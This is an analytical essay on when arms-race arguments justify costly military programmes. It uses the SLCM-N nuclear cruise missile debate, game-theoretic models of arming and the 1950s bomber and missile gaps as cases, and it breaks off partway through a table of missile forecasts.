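# Arms-Race Arguments for Costly Military Programmes, and How Far They Apply to AI Competition with China

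## The argument, its premises and what “necessary” means

An arms-race argument is the claim that a government must pay for a military programme because a rival has, or will soon have, a capability that it must match or exceed. Governments have made this argument for battleships, bombers and missiles, and American officials and technology companies now make it for artificial intelligence, with China as the rival. The argument can be sound, because rivals do arm, sometimes in secret, and a state that waits for certainty may act too late. But the argument is hard for outsiders to check, because much of the evidence is secret and many of the people who can read it work for the services that want the funding.

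An arms race is a competition in which two or more states build up their forces, each at least partly in response to the other. Whether states are responding to each other can be disputed. Trachtenberg (2026), in *Deterrence, Missile Defense and Arms Control*, denies that the United States is in a nuclear arms race. In an essay first published in 2020, he points out that Russia, China and North Korea had spent two decades deploying new nuclear weapons while the United States mostly kept its old ones. An arms-race argument does not depend on settling this dispute. Its premise is that a rival has a dangerous capability, and the rival's reasons for building it matter only for predicting how the rival will respond to the next American weapon.

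A near-peer rival is a state strong enough to contest another's military lead, though not necessarily its equal. American officials use the term mainly for Russia and China. A fielded system is one in service with operating units, not one that has only been displayed, tested or funded. A security dilemma arises when steps one state takes for its own safety make another less safe and lead it to respond. Missile defence is the usual example, because a state that builds it for protection weakens its rival's deterrent, and the rival buys more missiles in response.

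A capability gap is a difference between two sides on a stated measure at a stated date. Much of the confusion about gaps comes from leaving out the measure, because a country can be behind in missile stocks and still be likely to win a war. *The Arsenal of Democracy*, a December 2025 article on deterring China, says that President Kennedy exaggerated his "missile gap" with the Soviet Union but that today's gap with China in conventional missiles is real. China has thousands of precision missiles and can quickly make thousands more. The United States has, on public estimates, fewer than 3,000 of its main air-launched cruise missile and about 400 of its long-range anti-ship missile. Yet the same article reports that, in the best public wargames, the United States would probably win a large war with China today, though with significant losses.

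### Five premises

Spelled out, the argument has five premises:

1. The rival has the capability, or will soon have it.
2. The balance is moving the rival's way.
3. That shift would do serious harm.
4. The programme would prevent the harm in time.
5. The programme is worth its cost, counting the rival's response and the alternatives.

Each premise can fail while the others hold. Suppose a navy asks for a new interceptor because a neighbour has reportedly built a missile that can sink ships at long range. Premise 1 fails if the missile is only a mock-up, even if the neighbour is launching warships fast enough to shift the naval balance anyway. Premise 2 fails if the missile is real but the neighbour has stopped buying it and the navy's defences are improving. Premise 3 fails if the stock of missiles is growing but the navy has no reason to sail within their range. Premise 4 fails if the danger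 is as great as the navy fears but the interceptor would not be ready until years after the war. Premise 5 can fail even if the other four hold, either because decoys would do the job for a tenth of the price or because the neighbour can add missiles more cheaply than the navy can add interceptors.

Proof that the rival's weapon exists therefore establishes only one of the five premises, though it tends to get most of the publicity. A constant gap can also be dangerous, so an advocate may drop premise 2 and argue from the existing gap, but premise 3 must then be about the gap itself. A programme may also be worth funding for reasons unrelated to a rival's progress, such as replacing worn-out equipment.

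### A live case: the nuclear cruise missile

The US Navy is developing a nuclear-armed cruise missile, the SLCM-N, to launch from attack submarines. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Nuclear-Armed Sea-Launched Cruise Missile (SLCM-N)* (2025), the Navy deployed an earlier weapon of this kind, a nuclear version of the Tomahawk, in the mid-1980s. It took the missile off its vessels by mid-1992 and finished retiring it in 2013, after the Obama administration had called it redundant. The first Trump administration proposed a successor in 2018. It also ordered the W76-2, a low-yield warhead for submarines' existing ballistic missiles, which was in service by 2020. The Biden administration tried to cancel the cruise missile in 2022, but Congress kept funding it and then required by law that it reach initial service by the end of September 2034.

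A later law requires a limited capability two years sooner, by September 2032. The design is still at an early stage. The Navy moved Raytheon's version from concept work into development only in November 2026, according to UA.News' *US Navy signs agreement with Raytheon to develop nuclear missile*, and other companies have competing projects.

The newest cost figures are in the *Weapon Systems Annual Assessment* (2026) from the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal spending for Congress. Officials told GAO that the programme would cost between $15 billion and $20 billion to acquire. The warhead alone could cost nearly $5 billion, and it is unclear whether that range includes it. Both estimates are early, and GAO expects them to change. The Navy would not release its own cost and quantity data. An older, often repeated estimate of $10 billion covers only 2023 to 2032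 and omits later production, integration, storage and operations. For comparison, the Congressional Budget Office projects in *Projected Costs of U.S. Nuclear Forces, 2025 to 2034* (2025) that the whole American nuclear force will cost $946 billion over ten years.

The official case is a gap argument. Admiral Wolfe, who then ran the programme, told Congress in *FY 2027 Budget Request for Nuclear Forces and Atomic Energy Defense Activities* (2026) that adversaries have a regional nuclear capability "for which the United States has limited response options". The fullest public defence is *Not Imaginary* (2026) by Amato, who led the drafting of the Pentagon's 2018 and 2022 nuclear reviews. It responds to Tilden's War on the Rocks article, *Contriving Imaginary Gaps in Nuclear Deterrence* (2026). Tilden had spent some 30 years in the Department of Energy, partly in its intelligence office.

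The two men barely differ on premise 1. Both accept that Russia and China field regional nuclear weapons, and Amato adds that Russia has a large lead in number and variety. But a July assessment by the Federation of American Scientists, cited by UA.News, found no nuclear cruise missiles in China's active arsenal, so an American cruise missile would be a response to other kinds of Chinese weapons.

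The trend is less clear. Discussions of the missile usually cite the Pentagon's projection that China will go from just over 600 warheads in 2024 to more than 1,000 by 2030. That projection counts all Chinese warheads, and growth in China's intercontinental missile force is weak evidence about the regional balance. The 2018 review described new lower-yield Russian weapons coming into service, but Amato writes that Russia "retains" its advantage. The gap is mostly long-standing, and Washington created part of it by withdrawing its own regional weapons after the Cold War.

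The dispute is mainly about premise 3. Advocates describe a war in which Russia attacks a NATO member, does badly in the conventional fighting, and fires one or two small nuclear weapons to make the alliance stop. The American president wants a prompt and roughly proportionate reply. The obvious choice is the stock of nuclear bombs in Europe, which fighter aircraft would have to deliver. But Amato argues that by then Russia may have spent days or weeks hitting the airfields and storage sites with conventional weapons, many of the aircraft may be gone, and the survivors would have to get through Russian air defences. In the Indo-Pacific there are no such aircraft. If Moscow or Beijing expects the president to have no good reply, it may risk a small nuclear strike. Advocates argue that a missile on a submarine that is already nearby and hard to find would remove that expectation.

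Tilden responds that the president already has plenty of options, from conventional strikes to nuclear weapons of various yields, including the W76-2. He argues that American strategists rule these out by convention, because they hold that a small nuclear attack calls for a small, immediate response from within the region. No president has to follow that convention, and Russia and China would be rash to assume that the current one will. He grants that the new weapons may be militarily useful, but he worries most about how officials talk about them. By announcing a gap, officials tell adversaries that the president's options are limited, and because the missile is not due until 2034, they also reveal how long the gap will last. He recalls that in 2007 three cabinet secretaries called a new warhead vital to the stockpile's long-term reliability. The next year Congress refused to fund it, and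 many of the officials who had issued the warnings went back to vouching for the old warheads.

Amato objects that Tilden cannot call the gap imaginary and also complain that people are revealing it. That seems wrong, since a false rumour of weakness can do harm precisely because it is false. Amato's better answer is that Russia and China study the balance for themselves and do not need American op-eds. He also makes a fair point about aircraft and airfields, which is a matter of engineering and geography, not convention. But that point does not apply to the W76-2, which is carried by submarine. Neither man has much evidence of what leaders in Moscow and Beijing believe. Amato quotes President Putin boasting in June 2026 that Europeans were "more or less defenseless" against Russia's tactical nuclear weapons. The boast shows that Putin sees an advantage, but not whether he would risk a war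 on it.

This reflects an older disagreement about what deterrence requires. *The Great Divide in US Deterrence Thought* (2020) describes two schools, one that thinks deterrence is easy and one that thinks it is difficult, with largely incompatible standards. The first school, whose view appears in the Stimson Center's *Why Strategic Superiority Still Doesn't Matter* (2026), holds that a force is sufficient if it can survive any attack and inflict unacceptable damage in return, and that anything more signals offensive intent and invites countermeasures. Someone who holds that view will reject premise 3 however many weapons Russia turns out to have.

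The Navy said in its budget request for 2023 that the missile would come "late to need". The present schedule allows less than nine years from the programme's formal start in December 2025 to initial service, while GAO puts the average for major programmes at over twelve. If the missile took twelve years, it would arrive at the end of 2037. The delay does not defeat the argument for building it, because the danger may last until it arrives. But the missile would arrive too late for a war over Taiwan in this decade, so fear of such a war is not a reason to build it.

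Premise 5 has to account for more than the programme's price, including how rivals respond. According to the Congressional Research Service, the Biden administration objected that nuclear missiles would take space on submarines from conventional ones and burden crews with extra training and maintenance. Critics also warned, in The Maritime Executive's *White House Seeks to Cancel U.S. Navy's Nuclear Cruise Missile* (2022), that an enemy might mistake a conventional cruise missile for a nuclear one. Tilden notes that Russia and China both cite American missile defences as a reason for their own build-ups, an example of the security dilemma. Trachtenberg answers such worries with a line from Harold Brown, President Carter's defence secretary: "When we build, they build; when we cut, they build." If Brown was right, rivals would build up even without a new American weapon.

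The missile's history shows that the premises are separate, since one can accept the threat in full and still turn down the programme. The 2018 and 2022 reviews, which the same team drafted, both found that Russia had a larger regional arsenal and might use it to escape defeat. The 2018 review proposed the missile, but the 2022 review cancelled it. By 2022 the W76-2 was in service, and the defence secretary, Lloyd Austin, judged the cruise missile's marginal value "far outweighed by the cost".

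### Two senses of "necessary"

People who say a weapon was necessary may mean that it was necessary in hindsight or that it was reasonable at the time. A weapon was necessary in hindsight if the state would have been worse off without it, given what the rival did and would have done. Building it was reasonable at the time if it was a sound choice on the information then available.

Fire insurance shows the difference. A family owns a $400,000 house that has a one in 500 chance of burning down in a given year. The average annual loss is $800, and the insurer charges $1,000. The family buys the policy because it could never afford to rebuild, and the year passes without a fire. In hindsight the family spent $1,000 for nothing, but it was still right to buy the policy. If the insurer had charged $20,000, buying it would have been foolish, even though it would still have been insurance.

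The same arithmetic applies to the five premises. If each has an 80 per cent chance of being true, given that the earlier ones are, the chance that all five are true is 0.8⁵, or about one in three. A programme that rests on them will probably prove unnecessary in hindsight, but it may still be reasonable if the harm is grave enough and the cost low enough. In public, however, governments usually present the rival's lead as a fact and the programme as necessary. *Don't Mind the Missile Gap* (Robinson, 2024) recounts that Kennedy continued his build-up as a hedge after learning in office that the United States was ahead in missiles. That decision should be judged by what he knew by then, not by his campaign speeches.

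Unlike insurance, weapons can change the danger they are meant to guard against. A weapon may alarm a rival into the build-up it was meant to offset, or it may deter an attack, whereas a fire policy makes fires neither more nor less likely. A missile that sits unused for thirty years may therefore have been a waste or a complete success, and nobody can tell which from the fact that it was never used.

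Different premises need different kinds of evidence. Intelligence estimates, compared with later counts, bear directly on the first two. A rival's opened archives bear on the third, because they record what its leaders wanted and feared, and they also show how those leaders responded. Theory, including game theory, can identify the conditions under which matching a rival would be worthwhile, which concerns the fourth and fifth premises, but it can't show whether those conditions held in a given year. Judging a programme in hindsight also requires a counterfactual history of what would have happened without it, and that depends heavily on the historian's judgement. Statistics on many rivalries can test whether states usually respond to each other's arming and whether races tend to end in war. For AI, the policy record shows which premises advocates defend at all. Measurements of AI systems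 and Chinese plans and budgets are evidence on the first two premises, and Chinese writings are also evidence on the third. The evidence on the last two so far comes mainly from models and exercises, which is weaker than evidence from wars that were avoided or weapons that were counted.

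## When theory says arming pays

Harold Brown's remark that rivals build whether the United States builds or cuts is a claim about how rivals respond, which is the subject of most arms-race theory. MIT OpenCourseWare's *The "Spiral Model" vs. the "Deterrence Model"* summarises two opposite accounts of that response, which the American political scientist Robert Jervis described in 1976. In the spiral model, a state threatens or punishes a rival, expecting better behaviour, but the rival becomes frightened or angry and readier to fight. The first state decides that it was too mild and threatens again. In the deterrence model, a state makes a concession, also expecting better behaviour, but the rival takes it for weakness, demands more, and may ignore the state's final warning. Both processes can lead to war through misjudgement, but the threats that would help in the deterrence model cause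 the conflict in the spiral model, and concessions do the reverse.

According to the handout, firmness is safest when the rival is an aggressor and knows it. It is also safer when the rival is strong, when its demands are illegitimate, or when granting them would help it take more. Conciliation may be safer with an aggressor that does not see itself as one. The handout's example is Germany under Kaiser Wilhelm II.

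Governments find it hard to believe that their own weapons frighten anyone. *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (Jervis, 1978) quotes a 1949 Senate hearing at which Dean Acheson, the secretary of state, agreed that only a country planning aggression had cause to fear the new NATO treaty. By that reasoning, a Soviet objection to NATO proved that the Soviets were planning aggression. Jervis also describes the opposite mistake, made by British leaders in the 1930s, who treated Hitler as a man with limited grievances, partly because of what they believed had caused the First World War.

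### Two payoff tables

Game theory makes the disagreement more exact. Suppose that states A and B must each decide whether to arm, without knowing what the other will do. In the tables below, A's payoff comes first in each cell, and higher numbers are better. This is a prisoner's dilemma:

| | B restrains | B arms |
|---|---|---|
| **A restrains** | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| **A arms** | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

If B holds back, A gets 4 by arming and 3 by holding back. If B arms, A gets 2 by arming and 1 by holding back. Arming is therefore A's best choice whatever B does, so intelligence about B's intentions makes no difference to A's decision. The same is true for B, so both arm and get 2 each, when they could have had 3 each if both had held back.

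In a stag hunt, each side likes mutual restraint best. The name comes from Rousseau's story of hunters who eat well if they trap a stag together but lose it if one of them chases a rabbit.

| | B restrains | B arms |
|---|---|---|
| **A restrains** | 4, 4 | 1, 3 |
| **A arms** | 3, 1 | 2, 2 |

A's better choice now depends on how likely it thinks B is to show restraint. If A puts that probability at p, its expected payoff is 4p + 1(1 − p), or 1 + 3p, from restraint and 3p + 2(1 − p), or 2 + p, from arming. Restraint is at least as good as arming when p is 50 per cent or more.

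Suppose B is 70 per cent likely to restrain. Restraint is then worth 3.1 to A, and arming 2.7. But if A's analysts exaggerate B's hostility and put the figure at 30 per cent, restraint appears to be worth only 1.9 and arming 2.3, so A arms and gives up an expected 0.4. If B sees the build-up in time to respond, its best reply is to arm as well, and both end up with 2. B's new weapons will then seem to confirm the analysts' estimate. With these numbers, a state also gives up an expected 0.4 if it makes the opposite mistake and trusts a rival that is really 30 per cent likely to restrain.

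Exaggerating the harm of being caught unarmed has a similar effect. If that outcome is worth −5 to A instead of 1, A should restrain itself only if B is at least 87.5 per cent likely to do the same. Jervis finds a disagreement about the size of this harm in the American debate over the hydrogen bomb. Opponents of a crash programme thought the United States had enough margin to survive a Soviet lead, while advocates thought one would make catastrophe almost certain. They were disagreeing about premise 3.

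Officials have sometimes drawn up such tables themselves. Jervis cites a British army memorandum of 1903 about railways near the Persian-Afghan border. The memorandum compared the results if only Britain built a line, if only Russia did, and if both did, and concluded that Britain should build. It did not mention the possibility that neither would build.

Two states can sustain co-operation even in a prisoner's dilemma if they face it repeatedly. Suppose they face the first table every year, and each holds back until the other arms, then arms permanently. A state that cheats gets 4 this year and 2 in every later year, instead of a steady 3. It gains nothing overall by cheating if next year's payoff counts for at least half as much as this year's. Each side must notice cheating quickly, so Jervis recommends inspection and breaking a large bargain into a series of small ones. A state must also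 be able to survive the year in which its rival cheats.

### How one false alarm raises two budgets

The tables treat arming as a single yes-or-no choice. Lewis Fry Richardson, a British scientist who studied the arms build-up before the First World War, instead described two budgets that keep adjusting to each other. If x and y are the two countries' levels of arms, then:

dx/dt = ky − ax + g

dy/dt = lx − by + h

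The left-hand sides are the rates at which the two levels change. The constants k and l measure how strongly each country reacts to the other's arms, and a and b measure how strongly the burden of its own arms holds it back. Grievance or suspicion, represented by g and h, would lead a country to arm even against a disarmed neighbour. The two levels settle if ab is greater than kl, that is, if the burdens outweigh the reactions.

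If k = l = 1, a = b = 2 and g = h = 10, both countries settle at 10, because 10 − 20 + 10 = 0. Suppose a false report then doubles the first country's suspicion, raising g to 20. If the second country stayed at 10, the first would settle at 15. But the second country reacts by moving towards 12.5, the first reacts to that by moving towards 16.25, and the adjustments shrink until the first settles at about 16.7 and the second at about 13.3. The second country has raised its budget by a third, though it was not misinformed and its own suspicion did not increase.

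The closer kl comes to ab, the more a false alarm adds to spending. With k = l = 1.5, the same change in g adds 20 units to the two budgets combined, rather than the earlier 10. With k = l = 3, both budgets keep rising without settling.

PRIO's *Lewis F Richardson* reports some evidence that models of this kind fit the military spending of rivals such as India and Pakistan, though whether they fit rivalries in general is a statistical question. *Stability analysis of Richardson models with delay for confrontation between two countries* (2026) makes the timing more realistic by adding the lag between deciding on weapons and receiving them, and works out when the two countries' arms levels still settle. Richardson's equations describe what two governments will do if they keep reacting at fixed rates, without modelling any decision by either. They can therefore show that a false alarm is expensive,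 but not whether a government should respond to a real threat.

### How small doubts spread

In a stag hunt, both sides prefer mutual restraint, and they should be able to agree on it if they both know this. Baliga and Sjöström's *Arms Races and Negotiations* (2004) shows how a small doubt about the other side's preference can prevent that agreement.

In their model, two states choose at the same time whether to buy a new weapon. If neither buys it, each gets 0. A state that buys incurs a cost c, which can be financial, political or moral and is known only to that state. It also gains a small amount µ if the other does not buy. A state that does not buy while the other does loses d, which is larger than any possible c. A state whose cost is below µ will buy the weapon whatever it expects the other to do. Every other state would prefer that neither side bought it.

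Suppose, for illustration, that d is 10, µ is 0.4, and each state's cost is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 8. Only 5 per cent of possible states are then bound to arm. But a state that puts the chance of facing an armed rival at q will arm if its cost is below (1 − q)µ + qd. When q is 5 per cent, that threshold is 0.88, which covers 11 per cent of possible states. Each side can work this out, so each must allow for an 11 per cent chance of an armed rival, which raises the share to 18 per cent. Further rounds raise it to 27, 37, 50, 65 and 82 per cent, and then to everyone. A race is therefore certain, even though there was a 95 per cent chance that any given side did not want one.

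Baliga and Sjöström's general requirement, the multiplier condition, is that F(c)d ≥ c for every c, where F(c) is the probability that a state's cost is c or less. Put less formally, there must be enough states at every level of reluctance that fear of their arming leads slightly more reluctant states to arm too. If 5 per cent of states were bound to arm but all the others had costs between 6 and 8, a 5 per cent risk would not be enough to make any of the others arm, and mutual restraint would remain possible. The fear also spreads only if there is doubt on both sides, so it does not spread if one state's preferences are common knowledge.

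This result is stronger than the one in the stag hunt because nobody in this model makes a mistake, whereas the stag hunt result relies on an exaggerated estimate. But it is fragile, since it depends on how the costs are distributed, which no intelligence agency could measure. Governments also may not reason through eight rounds of what the other side must be thinking.

Talks can nearly eliminate the danger of an arms race if highly aggressive states are rare enough, even though neither side is bound by what it says. In the equilibrium that Baliga and Sjöström construct, peaceful states send a conciliatory message, and so do the most aggressive ones, who hope to arm against an unarmed opponent. States in between send a hawkish message. This makes the other side more likely to arm, but it removes any doubt about what the other side will do, and these states care most about matching the other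 side's choice. If both messages are hawkish, both sides hold back, because each has learned that the other is not a state that would arm no matter what. If one is hawkish and the other conciliatory, both sides arm. If both are conciliatory, peaceful states hold back and accept a small risk that their opponent is an aggressive state that will arm.

The two economists take their examples from British diplomacy. Before the First World War, Churchill sincerely proposed a naval holiday to Germany, and the Germans rejected it. In 1935, Hitler signed a naval agreement with Britain that he did not intend to keep. In a prisoner's dilemma, such talk is useless because both sides will arm whatever either one says.

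### What makes a race more likely

Jervis traced the payoffs in these models partly to two features of military technology and geography. The first is whether offence has the advantage over defence, meaning it is easier to destroy an enemy's army and take its land than to protect one's own. The second is whether states can tell defensive weapons from offensive ones.

Jervis suggests measuring the advantage in money, as the amount a state must spend on defence to offset each dollar its rival spends on attack. If 50 cents is enough, each response is smaller than the build-up that provoked it and the race gradually stops, as in Richardson's equations when k and l are small. If it takes two dollars, the responses grow. The ratio also matters for premise 5, under which the rival's response must be counted.

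The danger is greatest when offence has the advantage and offensive and defensive weapons look alike. Peaceful states then buy the same arms as aggressors and have reason to strike first. If defence has the advantage but the weapons still look alike, states can be fairly safe without alarming each other much, and Jervis thinks most of history has been like this. If offence has the advantage but the weapons differ, a peaceful state can show its intentions through the weapons it buys, and an aggressor's purchases give other states warning. States are safest when defence has the advantage and the weapons differ.

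Leaders' beliefs about military technology can matter more than the technology itself. Before 1914 Europe's governments thought that attack had a great advantage, and they armed and mobilised accordingly. Trenches and machine guns actually favoured the defence. Jervis argues that if leaders had understood this, Europe would have been in the safest of the four situations.

Nuclear weapons complicate the distinction. Land-based missiles can destroy other land-based missiles, so each side has to watch the other's total. Submarine-launched missiles are not the main weapon against other submarines, and Jervis thought in 1978 that they were probably too inaccurate to destroy many military targets. If both sides relied on them, each could build as many as it liked without the other having to respond. But this holds only if leaders think of nuclear war as all or nothing. Once they plan for limited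 strikes, a weapon meant to answer a limited strike can also be used to start one. This objection applies to the new American cruise missile, even though submarines will carry it. Jervis's remedy, which anticipated Tilden's, was for American officials to keep saying that limited nuclear war is impossible to control, because no rival would dare to start one unless it expected the United States to follow the same rules.

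Later theorists have disputed parts of this scheme. Montgomery (2006), in *Breaking out of the Security Dilemma*, argues that a peaceful state finds it harder to prove its intentions when defence has the advantage, because every state then has reason to buy defensive weapons. Trager (2024), in *The Offense Defense Balance and The Costs of Anarchy*, uses a formal model to argue that a greater advantage for offence can sometimes lead to better outcomes. Neither objection supports the view that more arms always mean more safety, but they do make it risky to infer a rival's intentions from the weapons it buys.

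### When a build-up is the best policy

In *When Are Arms Races Dangerous?* (2004), the political scientist Charles Glaser asks whether a build-up is the best way for a state to protect its security and other vital interests, whereas much writing on arms races is about whether they cause wars. He argues that a state should arm if its circumstances require it, even though the build-up may provoke a war, because the alternatives are worse. Glaser calls a build-up suboptimal if circumstances do not require it, since it leaves the state less safe than it could have been.

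Applying the test requires knowing three things, which Glaser set out for general readers in GW Research (2011): the state's own motives, its material position, and its information about the rival's motives. Material position includes wealth and how easy the state is to defend. Oceans help, as do nuclear weapons, which let a poorer state deter a much richer one. Because the state's information is one of the inputs, the test is closer to a test of whether a programme was reasonable at the time than of whether it proved necessary in hindsight.

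Glaser concludes that arming was the best option in few of the races he examined. He judges that Germany was wrong to start a naval race with Britain in the early twentieth century, that Japan was wrong to compete with the American navy from the 1930s, and that the United States was wrong to put multiple warheads on its missiles from the 1970s. Each had safer alternatives. In a review published by the Austrian Ministry of Defence, the reviewer found the reasoning in Glaser's 2004 article coherent but called it surprising that nearly every state in the case studies had armed against its own interests. The reviewer also doubted whether such cases could guide policy in a world with less evenly matched powers.

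The surprise is a reason for some caution. Governments may be bad at these decisions, perhaps because the armed services and industries that benefit from a programme help to decide on it. But a historian who knows the outcome can easily find an alternative that looks better now than it did to a minister in 1900. Glaser's question is still the right one to ask about an arms-race argument, because to answer it an advocate must compare the programme with something other than doing nothing.

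In 2011 Glaser was optimistic about the United States and China. He argued that the Pacific and their nuclear arsenals gave both a large defensive advantage, so both could protect their vital interests as China grew richer. Taiwan was his exception, because China regards it as a vital interest and the United States helps to protect it, so one side's defence there threatens what the other wants.

### Outspending a rival

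A richer state may see an arms race as an opportunity rather than a cost to avoid. If it can make a poorer rival spend more than the rival can afford, the rival may give up, accept a worse settlement or weaken its own economy, and the richer state may win without fighting. Advocates of this strategy usually have the Soviet Union in mind.

An arms race can favour the richer state. If one state's economy is three times the size of its rival's and it spends 4 per cent of its income on the competition, the rival must spend 12 per cent to match it dollar for dollar. In Richardson's terms, the burden of arms restrains the poorer country more. A lead that the rival cannot close may also deter it by persuading it that war is hopeless.

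But the rival may not need to match every dollar. If it can offset each one for 25 cents, it needs to spend only 3 per cent of its income, and the richer state is under greater strain. A strategy of exhaustion therefore works best when the richer state can choose weapons that are expensive to counter. It works less well against a rival with an economy of similar size, because the difference in wealth is smaller. It fails if the rival declines to race and relies on a small nuclear force that can survive an attack.

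A rival that is losing may also decide to fight while it still can. According to History News Network's *Do Arms Races Cause Wars?*, Hitler accepted in 1939 that the arms race had turned against him, because his opponents had greater resources and more room to expand production, and he chose to risk a general war. Britain and France should not have armed less, but their growing strength did not deter him. A strategy of outspending a rival therefore needs a plan for the years when the rival can see that it is losing and is still strong enough to attack.

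### Which game is being played

A prisoner's dilemma and a stag hunt lead to different advice, and theory can't show which game two real governments are in. In either game, a rival may arm, whether because it wants to get ahead or because it fears being left behind. Glaser (2024), in *Fear Factor*, distinguishes states by motive, noting that the usual prescription for a greedy state is to deter it, whereas with an insecure state policymakers have to reckon with the security dilemma.

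In the game theorists call chicken, both sides regard mutual arming as the worst outcome, so the best reply to a rival that is sure to arm is to back down. Toughness may then make the rival give way, provided that the rival is not counting on its own toughness to do the same. Baliga and Sjöström (2019), in *The Strategy and Technology of Conflict*, find that toughness provokes toughness when conflict does little damage and moving first brings a large advantage, and that otherwise it encourages the other side to give way. Whether both conditions hold depends on the two states involved, and they may disagree about it.

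The models also leave out much that a government would want to know. Repeated prisoner's dilemmas can explain why states race but, as Arlt notes in a comparison of formal models, they don't address whether racing leads to war. Some models do include a decision to attack, but the political scientist Fearon points out that several of these allow only one round of arming, which makes them a poor guide to how a race develops.

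A government could try to find out which game it is in by showing restraint and watching what its rival does. This might end the race in a stag hunt, but in a prisoner's dilemma it brings the worst payoff, so a cautious government will try it only in small steps, if at all. Asking the rival is less risky but also less informative. In Baliga and Sjöström's earlier model, every state gains if its opponent stays unarmed, and both the most peaceful and the most aggressive states send the conciliatory message.

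## The bomber gap and the missile gap, estimated and counted

American intelligence badly overestimated future Soviet forces twice in the 1950s, even though counting a rival's weapons ought to be easier than learning its intentions. It forecast that the Soviet Union would soon have hundreds of long-range bombers, and then hundreds of long-range missiles. Generals and politicians used the forecasts to argue for more American bombers and missiles. Historians can now compare both forecasts with what the Soviets built, which directly tests premises 1 and 2.

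### The bomber gap

In July 1955 the Soviet air force flew its new jet bomber, which the Americans called the Bison, over Moscow for Aviation Day. American air attachés counted ten aircraft, then nine, then another nine, 28 in all. US Air Force intelligence reasoned that a country flying 28 at once had probably built about twice as many. CIA's *The Riddle Inside the Enigma* attributes the count to a deception in which the same ten or so aircraft apparently circled and passed the stand again. The journalist Fred Kaplan, in a history reprinted in Bird and Bird's collection *Penetrating the Iron Curtain*, notes that nobody has confirmed the deception.

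Air Force analysts started from the display and projected future numbers using the floor space of the Moscow factory, which they worked out from captured German reconnaissance photographs. They assumed that the factory ran two shifts, that its workers would get faster with practice, and that a second factory would follow. On that basis they forecast about 500 bombers by the early 1960s. According to Kaplan, American targeting studies had found that the Soviets would need about that many for the attack that analysts believed they wanted to make. The forecast therefore fit what analysts already believed about Soviet aims, and they treated the fit as confirmation.

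In March 1956 the US intelligence agencies issued a National Intelligence Estimate (NIE), their agreed written judgement, on the Soviet ability to attack the United States. They wrote that the Soviet Union could acquire the projected force by 1959 and probably would, but that they could not say so with confidence. One reason they gave was that Soviet leaders might decide to concentrate on missiles, as they soon did.

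A team of CIA economists under Ed Proctor found a better way to count Bisons, using their tail numbers. These ended in 10 to 14, 20 to 24 or 30 to 34, but never in 15 to 19 or 25 to 29. The team concluded that the factory was making the aircraft in batches of five, not ten as the Air Force had assumed. That would make production about half the official figure, and there was no sign of a second shift or a second factory. The Air Force reasonably objected that the sample was too small to prove this, but it had no better evidence for batches of ten.

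Accounts differ on what the U-2, a high-altitude American spy plane, contributed when it began flying over the Soviet Union in the summer of 1956. In one popular version, a pilot photographed 30 Bison bombers at a single airfield that July, and analysts made the scare worse by multiplying that figure by the number of Soviet bases. According to CIA's *The End of the Bomber Gap*, the July flights photographed nine long-range bomber bases and found no Bisons at any of them, and the White House used this evidence to refuse the Air Force extra B-52 bombers. Both versions can be true only if the 30 aircraft were at an airfield other than these nine. Cold War Museum's *The Impact of U.S. Aerial Reconnaissance during the Early Cold War (1947-1962)* accepts the finding about the nine bases, but cautions that it did not by itself settle whether the Soviets were producing the aircraft.

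The declassified estimates do not fully support either version. John Eisenhower compared two of them for his father's White House in *Memorandum From John Eisenhower to Goodpaster*. In the 1957 estimate, issued more than a year after the flights, the agencies acknowledged that production had fallen short of the 1956 forecast but still projected 400 to 600 heavy bombers and tankers for 1960. The Army and the Joint Staff thought even these figures too high. The projection for 1960 did not fall to between 100 and 200 until the 1958 estimate. The photographs therefore did not send the forecasts sharply upwards, as the popular version implies. They did not end the dispute either, partly because the CIA cleared so few people to see U-2 photographs that many of its own analysts worked without them.

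Kaplan credits the Soviet missile programme with ending the dispute. Once the Soviets had a long-range missile, analysts could drop the large bomber forecast and keep their view of Soviet aims. The Soviets eventually built fewer than 100 Bisons, though the Air Force had at one point predicted 600 to 800. They also kept about 100 Bears, a slower turboprop bomber, in service. By mid-1961 the American estimate was about 150 heavy bombers of both types, close to the 1958 forecast and far below the 1957 one.

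Congress acted on the high forecasts and in 1956 gave the Air Force roughly $900 million more than President Eisenhower had requested. The United States later built almost 750 B-52s and more than 2,000 of the smaller B-47s. Fear of a bomber gap cannot explain all of this, since both aircraft were already in production when the Bisons flew over Moscow, but it sped up and enlarged a programme that the Air Force already wanted.

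### Sputnik and the Gaither report

In August 1957 the Soviet Union announced that it had tested an intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM), which can carry a nuclear warhead between continents. On 4 October it launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite. In November a US National Intelligence Estimate (NIE) concluded that the Soviet Union could have 500 operational ICBMs by the end of 1962, or a year earlier with a crash programme. Kaplan finds no hard evidence for the number and says Air Force intelligence reused it from its forecast of Soviet bombers.

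Five days before that estimate, a panel of outside experts had given Eisenhower a secret report, usually called the Gaither report after the panel's first chairman. Eisenhower had asked mainly about protecting civilians from nuclear attack, but the Security Resources Panel (1957) put protecting the bombers of Strategic Air Command first, because American deterrence depended on them. It warned that by 1959 Soviet ICBMs might be able to destroy nearly all of them on the ground.

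The panel's most urgent measures would cost $19 billion between 1959 and 1963. Bombers would be spread over more bases, with radars to warn of missiles and crews ready to take off within 7 to 22 minutes. The Navy would get its Polaris missile submarines sooner. The initial American ICBM force would grow from 80 missiles to 600, and the medium-range force from 60 to 240. Another $25 billion would go on air defences, fallout shelters and other protection for the population. Together, these measures would have added nearly $12 billion to the $38 billion defence budget in 1961, the peak year.

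The same report said the government had "too few solid facts" about Soviet capabilities, but the panel still named the next two years as critical. According to a record of a National Security Council meeting published by ICAAD, Eisenhower's science adviser, James Killian, first asked whether the panel's conclusion about the bombers was valid, and then what to do about it. The State Department's *Editorial Note* on the report shows that in January 1958 the Council ordered further studies of the main proposals, so Eisenhower neither adopted the whole programme nor dismissed it.

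The public got a more frightening version of the report. In another Council record from ICAAD, Vice President Richard Nixon complained that press accounts were "fantastically worse" than the report's contents.

### The missile forecasts against the count

The table compares the main forecasts with later counts. The forecasts for 1960 and the count of two Soviet missiles in place at the end of that year come from the Arms Control Association's *The Missile Gap Myth and Its Progeny*. Most of the other Soviet figures come from a once-secret CIA history that Bird and Bird reprint. The planned American figures are for the Atlas missiles then on the Air Force's schedule.

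| Forecast made | By | For | Soviet ICBMs forecast | Soviet ICBMs in fact | US ICBMs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Late 1957 | Air Force | 1960 | 500 | 2 at year's end | 24 planned |
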